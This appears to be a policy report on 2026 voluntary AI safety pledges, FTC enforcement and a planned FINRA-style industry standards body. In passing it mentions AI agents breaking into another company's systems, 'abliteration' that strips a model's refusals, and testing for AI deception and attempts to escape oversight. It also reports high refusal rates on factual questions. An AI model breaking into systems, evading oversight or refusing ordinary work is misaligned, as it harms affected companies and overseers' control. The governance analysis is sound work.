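- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls.
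- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Also by 31 January, it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

The board meeting is the least firm of these commitments. The White House statement says only that companies "will aim to" hold it, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

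There is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could sign a contract in December, adopt its standards in January and wait years for the auditor's conclusions without missing a deadline. The first board meeting may well come before the auditor has any findings, and the directors would then have to judge compliance from what the company's own staff tell them.

The auditor is also due a month before the standards. This could help if the auditor points out gaps while the company can still easily close them. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later have to assess its own advice.

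Companies had only four weeks between the meeting and the first deadline, which favours evaluators they already work with. Anthropic and OpenAI could try to count their existing partners, but it is not clear that all of them would qualify. The accord allows for an "auditor or evaluator", while the December statement refers to hiring an auditor, and some of these partners work unpaid. The outside organisation's job also changed slightly, from checking a company's controls in September to monitoring "model safety" in December. An organisation that only tests models might meet the December wording without doing the audit that the companies promised in September.

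LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them. Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary, which fits the accord better.

None of the deadlines had passed by 6 December, so it was too early to judge compliance. The roadmaps will be the easiest part to check because companies have to announce them, whereas a company could hire an auditor without naming it.

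### The Paris call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris meeting, which around 50 people joined by video. Official accounts differ on which governments signed. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian prime minister's office left out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026).

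The Canadian list of six is probably right. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, reports that leaders of eight countries joined the talks, and those eight plus France are the nine on the Dutch list. The Dutch government seems to have counted every country at the talks as a signer, although the declaration is open to new signers and the other three countries could have joined later.

The ten companies on the Canadian list are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch list omits Sakana AI. Four civil society groups also signed, including LawZero, the safety organisation of Yoshua Bengio, who worked on the EU code.

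The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Al Bayan adds that the list of participants included no official representative of the European Union, the only potential signatory in the region with a binding law on frontier models.

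The text is much longer and broader than the American accord. Governments, researchers and developers promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and tools. They agree to publish evaluation results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings, and to create a public repository that could hold test methods and results. These are standard-generating commitments, and the repository would also have a programme function if the signers built and paid for it together.

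Developers take on several duties of their own:

- They will disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models.
- They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- They will build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.
- They will work on a clear governance structure with enough resources and independent oversight.

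The shutdown mechanism is the most concrete of these and resembles the requirement in California's vetoed SB 1047. But the signers promised only to build the mechanism, and did not promise to use it or agree on what should trigger its use. The phrase "within their control" also excludes copies of an open-weight model running on other people's computers, which the developer cannot shut down. The declaration addresses open weights separately. In it, developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests, but they don't promise any particular response.

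In the third part of the declaration, on incidents, signers promise to share information and set up early warning systems, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. This gives the declaration a procedural function that the American accord lacks. If OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems again, a working early warning system could alert Microsoft and the French government at the same time.

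However, the declaration sets no deadline for reporting an incident and puts nobody in charge of the alerts. Signers only agree to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help". They mention the government institutes' network as a way to make evaluations more comparable, but give it no authority to check what companies do. Stanciuc notes that the declaration contains no shared risk limits. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that it lacked enforcement power, and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

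### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III invited AI executives and others to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that works on transatlantic relations, then ran confidential discussions that produced ten principles. About 60 people from the technology sector attended the September meeting, according to 24 Chasa's *Крал Чарлз III приветства приемането на 10 принципа*, and the king took no part in the drafting.

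It is unclear whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the companies helped to draft the principles and agreed to them, but that none has formally signed. The Ditchley Foundation's own announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), mentions participants and contributors, not signatories. The safest conclusion is that these companies publicly support the principles but have not signed them. Nvidia sent representatives to the launch at Buckingham Palace, but Huang did not attend.

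The principles are broader than the other two pledges and require less of any one company. AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", according to the Associated Press report in WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Other principles concern the environment, work and a fair division of benefits and burdens. People must make any decision to kill someone, convict them or deny them medical care, rather than just approve what a machine proposes. The principles also state that "technical power confers no right to govern".

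On frontier safety, the text calls for rigorous testing before deployment and more investment in measuring and limiting risks. It also calls for international agreement on red lines for biological weapons, AI that copies itself and attacks on critical systems. These red lines could become strong rules, but only after governments agree on them. The principles themselves do not forbid developers from building systems that would cross these lines.

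The Ditchley Foundation says the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". No organisation has the job of checking whether companies follow the principles, and companies do not have to report on them. The document therefore has almost no rule-setting or procedural function. It better fits Young's broader idea of a generative function, which includes framing a problem so that it reaches policy agendas. The G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027 could test this, because Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a global AI agreement there. If that agreement used the Dumfries red lines, the principles would have had an effect, although Burnham's government might have proposed similar limits anyway.

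### Which company promised what

Only Anthropic and OpenAI are involved in all three pledges. The table covers the main American developers as well as Nvidia and Mistral. "Not named" means the organisers and press reports do not list the company among those at the launch of the Dumfries principles.

| Company | White House accord | Paris call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Took part |
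| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Took part |
| Google | Signed | Did not sign | Took part |
| Nvidia | Signed | Did not sign | Took part |
| Meta | Signed | Did not sign | Not named |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Signed | Did not sign | Not named |
| Microsoft | Did not sign | Signed | Took part |
| Amazon | Did not sign | Did not sign | Took part |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Signed | Not named |

The promises overlap most on outside evaluation. The Paris call adds little here for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised an external auditor in September without the qualification "where appropriate". Both have also signed the EU code, which gives them a more detailed duty to let outsiders test their riskiest models. Microsoft has signed the code too, so the Paris call adds little for it as well.

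The accord makes more difference to Meta, which has signed neither the EU code nor the Paris call. If Meta hires an auditor by 31 December, the accord will be a likely reason. It will be a less likely reason if Anthropic does so, because Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluators about two weeks before Trump's meeting. The Illinois audit law might eventually have led to the same result without the accord.

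Except on outside evaluation, the pledges mostly add to one another. Only the accord requires a board committee and sets dates, while shutdown mechanisms, a common format for results, and alerts between companies and governments appear only in the Paris call. But a common format becomes more useful as more developers adopt it, and this one would leave out Google, Meta and xAI, which are among the leading American laboratories. An alert system has the same problem, because the companies that signed in Paris might not hear about a flaw that Google found first.

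Signing a pledge is also weak evidence that a company will keep it. Mistral had already missed the Seoul deadline for publishing its own framework when it promised in Paris to help build a common one for evaluation and risk management.

### How the Federal Trade Commission could enforce a promise

None of the three pledges includes a penalty. In the United States, though, a company that misleads its customers about a voluntary promise can break consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement on deception, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

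- The company makes a claim, leaves something out or acts in a way that is likely to mislead people.
- Consumers who are behaving reasonably would be misled.
- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do.

The agency has applied this law before to a company's claim that it followed a voluntary industry code. In 2012, Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle charges over how it tracked users of Apple's Safari browser. One charge was that Google had misrepresented its compliance with an online advertising association's self-regulatory code.

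The FTC could seek a fine against Google because the company was already under an FTC order from an earlier privacy case. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can investigate, obtain an order that forbids the conduct, and impose requirements such as regular audits. It can then seek fines if the company violates the order.

Suppose one of the six companies tells customers in January that an independent auditor is checking its controls, but it has not hired one. The case against it would be fairly simple, because the claim is specific and false, and a hospital or bank might rely on it when choosing a model. If the company had hired an auditor but ignored the findings, the case would depend on what it had told customers about its response. A claim that its controls are "robust" would be even harder to challenge, because nobody has defined the word.

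A company could also argue that the accord is a political statement and not a claim to customers. The accord's wording weakens this argument, since the signers undertook to develop AI "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". A company that openly withdrew from the accord would be in a stronger position because it would no longer be claiming to follow it, although customers who had relied on earlier claims might still have grounds for complaint.

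The FTC is already investigating AI companies. It confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios, and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

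The FTC's investigation began in the summer, before the accord existed, so it was not opened to enforce the accord. It could still produce evidence about whether the companies' public descriptions of their safeguards were accurate. It also covers unfair practices, which do not depend on a promise. A practice can be unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Declining to sign the accord therefore did not exempt Microsoft and Amazon from FTC scrutiny.

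### Too little enforcement, too much discretion

Critics who want stronger rules point out that nothing in the accord makes a company comply. National Law Review observes that a developer could fail to hire a serious auditor, or hire one and hide the results, without legal consequence under the accord. The threat of an FTC case only partly fills this gap. The agency can act against false claims and unfair practices, but it cannot use the accord to order an audit or stop a release. An investigation may also take years, while developers release new models every few months.

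The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes a more favourable view of the accord. It likes that companies choose their own auditors without government licensing, and thinks the FTC gives the arrangement some force. It worries that the companies' duties are clear but the limits on the government are not. Officials have not explained what penalties a company might face, whether a good audit would protect it from legal action, or who would decide whether its controls are "robust". Developers that never signed know even less about what the government expects of them.

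Recent events give this complaint some support. The Cato Institute cites the use of export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as an example of a penalty that works like a ban on sales. The task force has also made demands beyond the accord, which contains no duty to report incidents to the government. In October it told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The warning did not come with a law that defined a duty to report.

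Even an inquiry that finds nothing can be expensive. Anthropic has said that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models. Ferguson's two positions add to the concern, because he helps oversee the accord at the task force and leads the agency that could sue a company over it. He may know better than anyone whether a signer has kept its word. But Trump created the task force partly to keep America ahead in AI. That could make its members reluctant to act against a leading American developer, or more willing to act against one that had fallen out with the administration.

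The two criticisms are compatible because a company cannot tell what will happen if it breaks the accord. A careless developer may expect no penalty, while a careful one may fear an arbitrary penalty. The government could reduce both problems by publishing the criteria for an acceptable audit, a deadline for finishing it and the consequences of missing the deadline. Congress would have to act for those consequences to include fines for a first violation.

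## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Six companies have promised the White House that each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but nobody has decided what qualifies an organisation to do these audits. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a body that would decide this and also write rules for testing models and reporting incidents. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

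As of 6 December, there was no reliable report that SAFA had launched. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. On that timetable, SAFA will probably open too late to vet the accord's first auditors. Most of what the public knows about the plan comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information in September, and the companies may have changed it since.

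### How the plan lost its government overseer

The plan grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026 and is now its chair. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a standards body that industry would mostly pay for and the federal government would oversee. The model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body through which an industry writes and enforces rules for its own members.

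The proposed body would work in stages:

1. It sets benchmarks that define a frontier model. Any developer whose model meets them counts as a "Frontier Lab", whatever its country and whether or not it publishes the model's weights.
2. These developers voluntarily share new models up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or get around safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that affect national security.
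4. Once the tests have proved effective, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter, and would eventually write its own secret tests so that developers could not train their models to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown among the developers.

Others had reached similar conclusions. Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate, had made his own proposal in April, and his article *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Google adopted the FINRA structure in a June policy paper. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Hassabis, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman all wanted outside testing and a body that could limit access to models it considered too dangerous. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea. Even David Sacks, a former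 White House AI adviser who generally opposed technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control, according to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026).

The plan was appealing partly because the government's approach that summer had been unpredictable. The Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic disable Fable 5, and the White House had then pressured OpenAI over GPT-5.6. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

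A federal version looked possible for a few weeks. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, described a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. An independent regulator would vet AI models and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that oversees FINRA. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan.

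The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration, while 李 points to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both explanations could be true, since Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea in a phone call that summer.

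Officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find consensus in the industry before the government got involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. Opposition from Meta and Nvidia made that hard. The three companies carried on without a government partner, though some of their representatives still hoped to find one later.

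### What the authority would do

The reported plan covers four main tasks, and the working group is debating a fifth.

| Task | Main function | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Support outside organisations that test models before release | Programme | Whether support means money, computing power or only coordination |
| Write rules for reporting safety and security incidents | Procedural | Who receives the reports, and how quickly |
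| Define how developers' earlier voluntary commitments should work in practice | Rule-setting | What happens to a company that ignores the definition |
| Set qualifications for independent auditors | Standard-generating | Whether anyone must use a qualified auditor |
| Test models itself (under debate) | Programme | How SAFA would share the work with the government |

SAFA's standard-generating work would also include writing the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluating. SAFA would be the first of these arrangements designed to serve all four functions. The Frontier Model Forum serves each to a small extent, but its rules for members are loose and it does not assess their models.

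Defining the earlier commitments could change more than any of the other four tasks. The Seoul signatories promised to keep their models' risks below thresholds each company chose for itself. SAFA could replace these with one biological threshold, name the tests that measure it and set how much time outside evaluators must have. If it adopted the 20 business days that the AEF-1 standard calls "often" necessary, a developer that gave SecureBio four days would be breaking a rule of its own industry, rather than falling short of a recommendation as it does now.

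SAFA's rules on incidents could also establish which other developers a company should warn, and when. OpenAI had no common procedure for this after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A rule could require members to report an incident to every other member within three days of discovering it, for example. The rule would need a shared definition of an incident, so SAFA would have to write that standard too.

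SAFA would qualify auditors, which the White House accord does not do, but California is also regulating them. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, has signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. He also signed SB 813, the bill on independent verification organisations, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). An auditor could therefore qualify in California but not under SAFA, or the reverse. If SAFA's standard were easier to meet, developers would have a reason to prefer it wherever state law did not apply.

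The reported shortlist for SAFA's leadership also raises a conflict of interest. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded and runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Barnes could be advising on qualifications that METR and its competitors would have to meet. The working group had not yet approached everyone on the list, so this conflict may never arise.

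### How FINRA works

FINRA took its present form in 2007 and regulates more than 3,000 firms. Its authority rests on five features:

- **Compulsory membership.** Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. A firm that FINRA expels generally has to leave that business.
- **Rule-writing.** FINRA drafts rules on matters such as how brokers advertise and what they may recommend. Most take effect only after the SEC has invited public comment and approved them, and the SEC can change existing rules.
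- **Examination.** FINRA's staff inspect firms' records and procedures, and can demand documents and testimony.
- **Discipline.** FINRA can fine, suspend or expel firms and bar individuals from the industry. They can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.
- **Government oversight.** The SEC inspects FINRA itself and can penalise it for failing to enforce the rules.

If examiners find that a firm has been steering retired customers into risky investments, FINRA can fine the firm and order it to repay the customers. A firm that refuses to pay risks losing its membership, and with it the right to trade. Firms comply with the fines and repayment orders because of this threat.

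In 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body cannot hold such power without government supervision.

| Feature | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | Not at first; frontier models would later have to pass its tests to enter the US market | No; terms of membership undecided |
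| Rule-writing | Yes | Yes |
| Examination | Tests of models, with help from outside auditors | Partly, through outside testers and auditors |
| Discipline | Failing models stay off the US market once the tests are compulsory | No powers announced |
| Government oversight | Yes, by an agency Hassabis did not name | No |

Like FINRA, SAFA would therefore write rules and carry out some examinations, but it would have none of the powers that FINRA uses to make brokers comply. A developer that disliked a rule could leave SAFA and keep selling its models. The rule might still matter if large customers, insurers or courts treated following it as evidence that a company was careful.

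Oversight also affects how many rules a self-regulatory body writes. Thomas argues that once its members have done enough to satisfy the law, their best strategy is to stop. The remedy is a supervisor that can request a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write its own if the response is inadequate. SAFA has no such supervisor, but California might have a similar effect. On 18 November, Newsom's expert group recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies that expected this to become law would have a reason to show that their own rules were good enough.

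### FINRA's record and the problem of funding

Critics of FINRA doubt that even its full set of powers is enough. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of putting the firms that fund it ahead of investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said its fines were so low that some large firms found paying them cheaper than complying.

FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labeled none in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding fault, but it worked from public records that others can check.

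A body that relies on three developers for money would be more exposed to this pressure than one with thousands of members. If one of SAFA's founders withdrew over an unwelcome audit, SAFA might lose a third of its budget. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, compares such funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes letting AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but using only outside money to define what "safe" and "tested" mean.

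Thomas suggests a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. No single developer could then threaten to withhold its share. He also wants independent members to outnumber industry representatives on the board, as they do at FINRA, where the split is 12 to 10. Both ideas are sensible, but the levy would need a law, and SAFA's founders have not announced a budget or a board.

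The nuclear industry offers a more encouraging example. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* argues that they acted out of self-interest, because one company's accident had damaged them all. Public support for nuclear power had fallen from 69% to 46% in two years. AI companies have a similar shared interest after the summer's incidents. But INPO's members also answer to a federal regulator that can shut down their plants, so INPO is poor evidence that self-regulation works without such a regulator.

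### Who would write the rules for whom

If three companies write the definition of a frontier model, they can choose which of their competitors it covers. In September, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who gets to write them and whose interests they protect.

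The commercial motive comes from competition with open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla that these models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Open-weight models are also cheaper, and customers can run them on their own machines. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told the publication that many of the companies' safety concerns were sincere but the companies were also commercially vulnerable.

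Rules can disadvantage open models without mentioning them. If SAFA required every developer to monitor its users and withdraw a model within a day of finding a dangerous flaw, OpenAI could comply by changing its servers, but a developer that had published its weights could not recall the copies. That may be a good reason to treat open weights as riskier, though the rule may also suit companies that sell only closed models. Because the rule could serve both purposes, its drafters' motives would not determine whether it was justified.

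Hassabis's proposal partly answers this objection by giving open-source developers seats on the board and exempting models below the frontier, including those from most startups and universities. But much of the proposal's protection came from government oversight, which SAFA lacks. Thomas would let the supervising agency define "frontier developer" because established companies have an interest in defining the term to suit themselves.

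The first round of evaluations would probably not include Meta or many open-model developers, though 李 notes that SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. This weakens the charge that the founders want to burden their rivals immediately, but it also means the rules would be in place before those rivals had much say in them.

Zuckerberg's opposition matters beyond Meta's own membership because the White House had made consensus a condition of its involvement. House Speaker Mike Johnson also told CNN, in a report republished by Scripps News, that the companies had no consensus on standards. He wanted them to meet at once and work out standards with the government.

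Two weeks later Zuckerberg and Huang signed the White House accord, which commits all six signers to regular meetings on standards. These meetings might produce the agreement that SAFA lacked. They might also make SAFA less necessary, since they already include Meta, Nvidia and xAI and are supported by a government task force.

Yoshua Bengio's larger concern was that even Hassabis's version began as a voluntary scheme. Bengio accepted the practical case for starting that way but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules, along with independent audits of whether companies met them. Hassabis had a rough version of such a roadmap, in which companies would eventually have to pass the tests to enter the American market. SAFA cannot promise this because only a government can impose that requirement.

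Supporters reply that a government agency would be too slow because frontier AI moves faster than federal rulemaking. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) makes this argument while acknowledging the conservative complaint that self-regulatory bodies are unaccountable. The argument supports letting specialists draft and update the tests, but it is a much weaker argument for doing without a supervisor, since FINRA has a supervisor even though it drafts its own rules.

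### Dividing the work with CAISI

Some members of SAFA's working group think CAISI has too few resources to test frontier models thoroughly and want SAFA to run additional evaluations.

They have some grounds for calling CAISI weak. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* finds that the centre has the right expertise but lacks money, authority and influence. It was only marginally involved in the government's decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the post because he had worked for Anthropic.

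SAFA could pay higher salaries and buy more computing power than CAISI, but it would find classified work harder because testers need security clearances and access to secret information about weapons and cyberattacks. One workable division would be for CAISI to run the tests that involve national security and for SAFA to test for problems such as deception and attempts to escape oversight. The two would still need a rule for conflicting results, because if CAISI found a model dangerous and SAFA passed it, the developer could cite whichever result it preferred.

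A private testing body would also be a target for spies. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that an organisation with early access to every leading laboratory's models would be among the most valuable espionage targets in the world. A thief who now has to break into three companies might need to break into only the testing body. SAFA could reduce this risk by testing models on the developers' computers and never holding the weights.

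Thomas proposes turning part of CAISI into the supervisor of the industry body. The supervisor would approve the body's rules, hear appeals and keep its own team for testing models before release. This would settle who makes the final decisions, but it would need an act of Congress and would give a much larger job to a centre that has struggled for influence.

### Antitrust limits on joint safety work

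SAFA would face the same antitrust risk as the accord's meetings on standards. American law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those that fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Courts would probably allow a shared test for biological risk, because developers could still compete on everything else. They would be much more likely to strike down an agreement to delay new models, because it resembles a limit on output.

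The Associated Press reported that Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Their positions are closer than they appear, because companies can probably share details of a jailbreak or agree on a test without a waiver. Frontier Model Forum members already exchange such information. A coordinated slowdown of the kind Hassabis mentioned would be hard to defend legally without a waiver.

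In their lawsuit of 18 September, chatbot subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Similar public statements are weak evidence of an agreement by themselves, since plaintiffs have to show that competitors agreed and did not merely reach the same view. SAFA's members would adopt written rules together, which would make an agreement much easier to prove.

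Government oversight would also help SAFA defend itself against antitrust claims. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commission rates, because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise them. A private SAFA could not use this defence.

The rule from *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) would also apply to SAFA. Makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private standards association with new members, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit, 394 to 390. The Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability, even though many governments routinely adopted the association's code as law. An open-model developer could bring a similar case if SAFA's founders used its rules to shut out a competitor.

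A 2004 law gives some antitrust protection to standards bodies that notify the government. Courts must weigh the benefits of their work, and successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, not the usual triple damages. But the law covers only bodies with open and balanced procedures, and SAFA might not qualify while three companies control it. The law also does not protect the companies that take part.

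There are at least three ways to reduce the uncertainty:

- Congress could pass an exemption for safety coordination. This would be the firmest protection and probably the slowest to arrive.
- The president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Thomas suggests this as a temporary basis for a self-regulatory body.
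- Regulators could publish guidance on which kinds of cooperation they consider lawful. It would not bind private plaintiffs such as the subscribers.

Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Guidance seems the better first step for testing and incident reports, where the legal risk is modest. It would be more useful coming from the FTC, which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department and could sue companies over standards the accord asks them to write.

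### Rivals testing each other's models

Developers can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for traits such as flattery and willingness to help with misuse. It found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated harmful requests more readily than its own models did, while OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Claude in most of the tests.

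OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own reasoning models refused far less often but gave more wrong answers. Each company therefore published unflattering results about itself as well as its rival, which makes the exercise more credible.

The test was still modest. The models were already on sale, so the findings could not affect the decision to release them, and each company knew less about how to get the best results from its rival's models than from its own. The relationship was also fragile. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking Anthropic's terms of service, though it said it would still allow safety testing.

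Testing unreleased models would be more useful and much harder to arrange. A rival's engineers have the skills to find flaws and a commercial incentive to find them. But they would also learn what their competitor was about to sell, and could train their own model on its answers. Under antitrust law, details of a forthcoming product and its release date are among the riskier things a company can share with a competitor.

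On 12 September, Amodei called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. By then they had been discussing a joint body for this purpose, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. A body with its own staff could keep most of the benefits of companies testing their rivals' models and avoid some of the dangers. For example, if Anthropic's engineers wrote a test for deception and gave it to the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), SAFA's staff could run it on OpenAI's next model, send the detailed results only to OpenAI and tell the other members only whether the model had passed.

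Thomas proposes a similar arrangement for writing rules. Member companies would lend specialists to the technical committees, while permanent staff who answered to the board would do the testing and audits. Rivalry between the companies could then help enforcement, because a developer that had paid to meet a standard would want its competitors to meet it too. This works less well when every member finds the same rule expensive, because all three founders would benefit from a lenient test and none would have a commercial reason to complain.

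## When one arrangement combines several functions

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would serve all four functions, which no existing arrangement has done in practice. In the table, "performed" means there is public evidence that people have used the function or acted differently because of it. "Stated only" means a document or plan provides for the function but there is no such evidence, sometimes because it is too early for any to exist.

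| Arrangement | Rule-setting | Procedural | Programme | Standard-generating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Stated only | Stated only | Absent | Performed |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Performed for publishing frameworks; stated only for withholding models | Stated only | Absent | Performed |
| EU code of practice | Stated only | Performed | Absent | Performed |
| Frontier Model Forum | Stated only | Performed | Performed | Performed |
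| AIIA and CAICT in China | Stated only | Stated only | Performed | Stated only |
| AISI and CAISI | Absent | Performed | Performed | Performed |
| International network of institutes | Absent | Performed | Performed | Stated only |
| AEF-1 standard | Absent | Absent | Absent | Performed |
| Embedded evaluators | Absent | Performed | Performed | Absent |
| White House accord, 2026 | Stated only | Stated only | Absent | Stated only |
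| Paris call | Stated only | Stated only | Absent | Stated only |
| Dumfries House Principles | Absent | Absent | Absent | Stated only |
| SAFA (planned) | Stated only | Stated only | Stated only | Stated only |

A few of these marks are close calls. The 2023 White House commitments get "stated only" for rule-setting because nobody knows how much of the work companies would have done anyway. The Seoul commitments get a slightly higher mark because some signatories, such as NVIDIA, published a first framework only after promising one.

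No arrangement in the table has both working rules about dangerous models and working tests of those models. Government institutes and embedded evaluators can find a serious flaw but have no rule to apply to it. The Seoul signatories have such a rule, but each company interprets its own version and decides whether it has complied.

### The case for combining

Suppose an industry body requires members to fix any jailbreak rated level 3 or above within a week. If one assessor rates a jailbreak 1 and another rates it 3, nobody can tell whether the deadline applies. Trial ratings would reveal the problem, and the body could rewrite the scale at a regular review. A body that set the rule, ran the trials and held the reviews could correct the rule within weeks.

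Standards also go out of date. For example, the token limit that government institutes used for cyber tests in 2025 was far too low by late 2026. Testers are likely to notice such problems first. They don't have to write the standards themselves, but they need to report problems quickly to the people who do.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, combines these functions with legal power. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* judges accountability by three conditions: outsiders can observe what a company does, a competent body can make the company justify it, and that body can impose consequences. It rates the FDA's regulation of AI medical devices as strong on all three. The agency reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, collects reports of harm afterwards and can order a recall.

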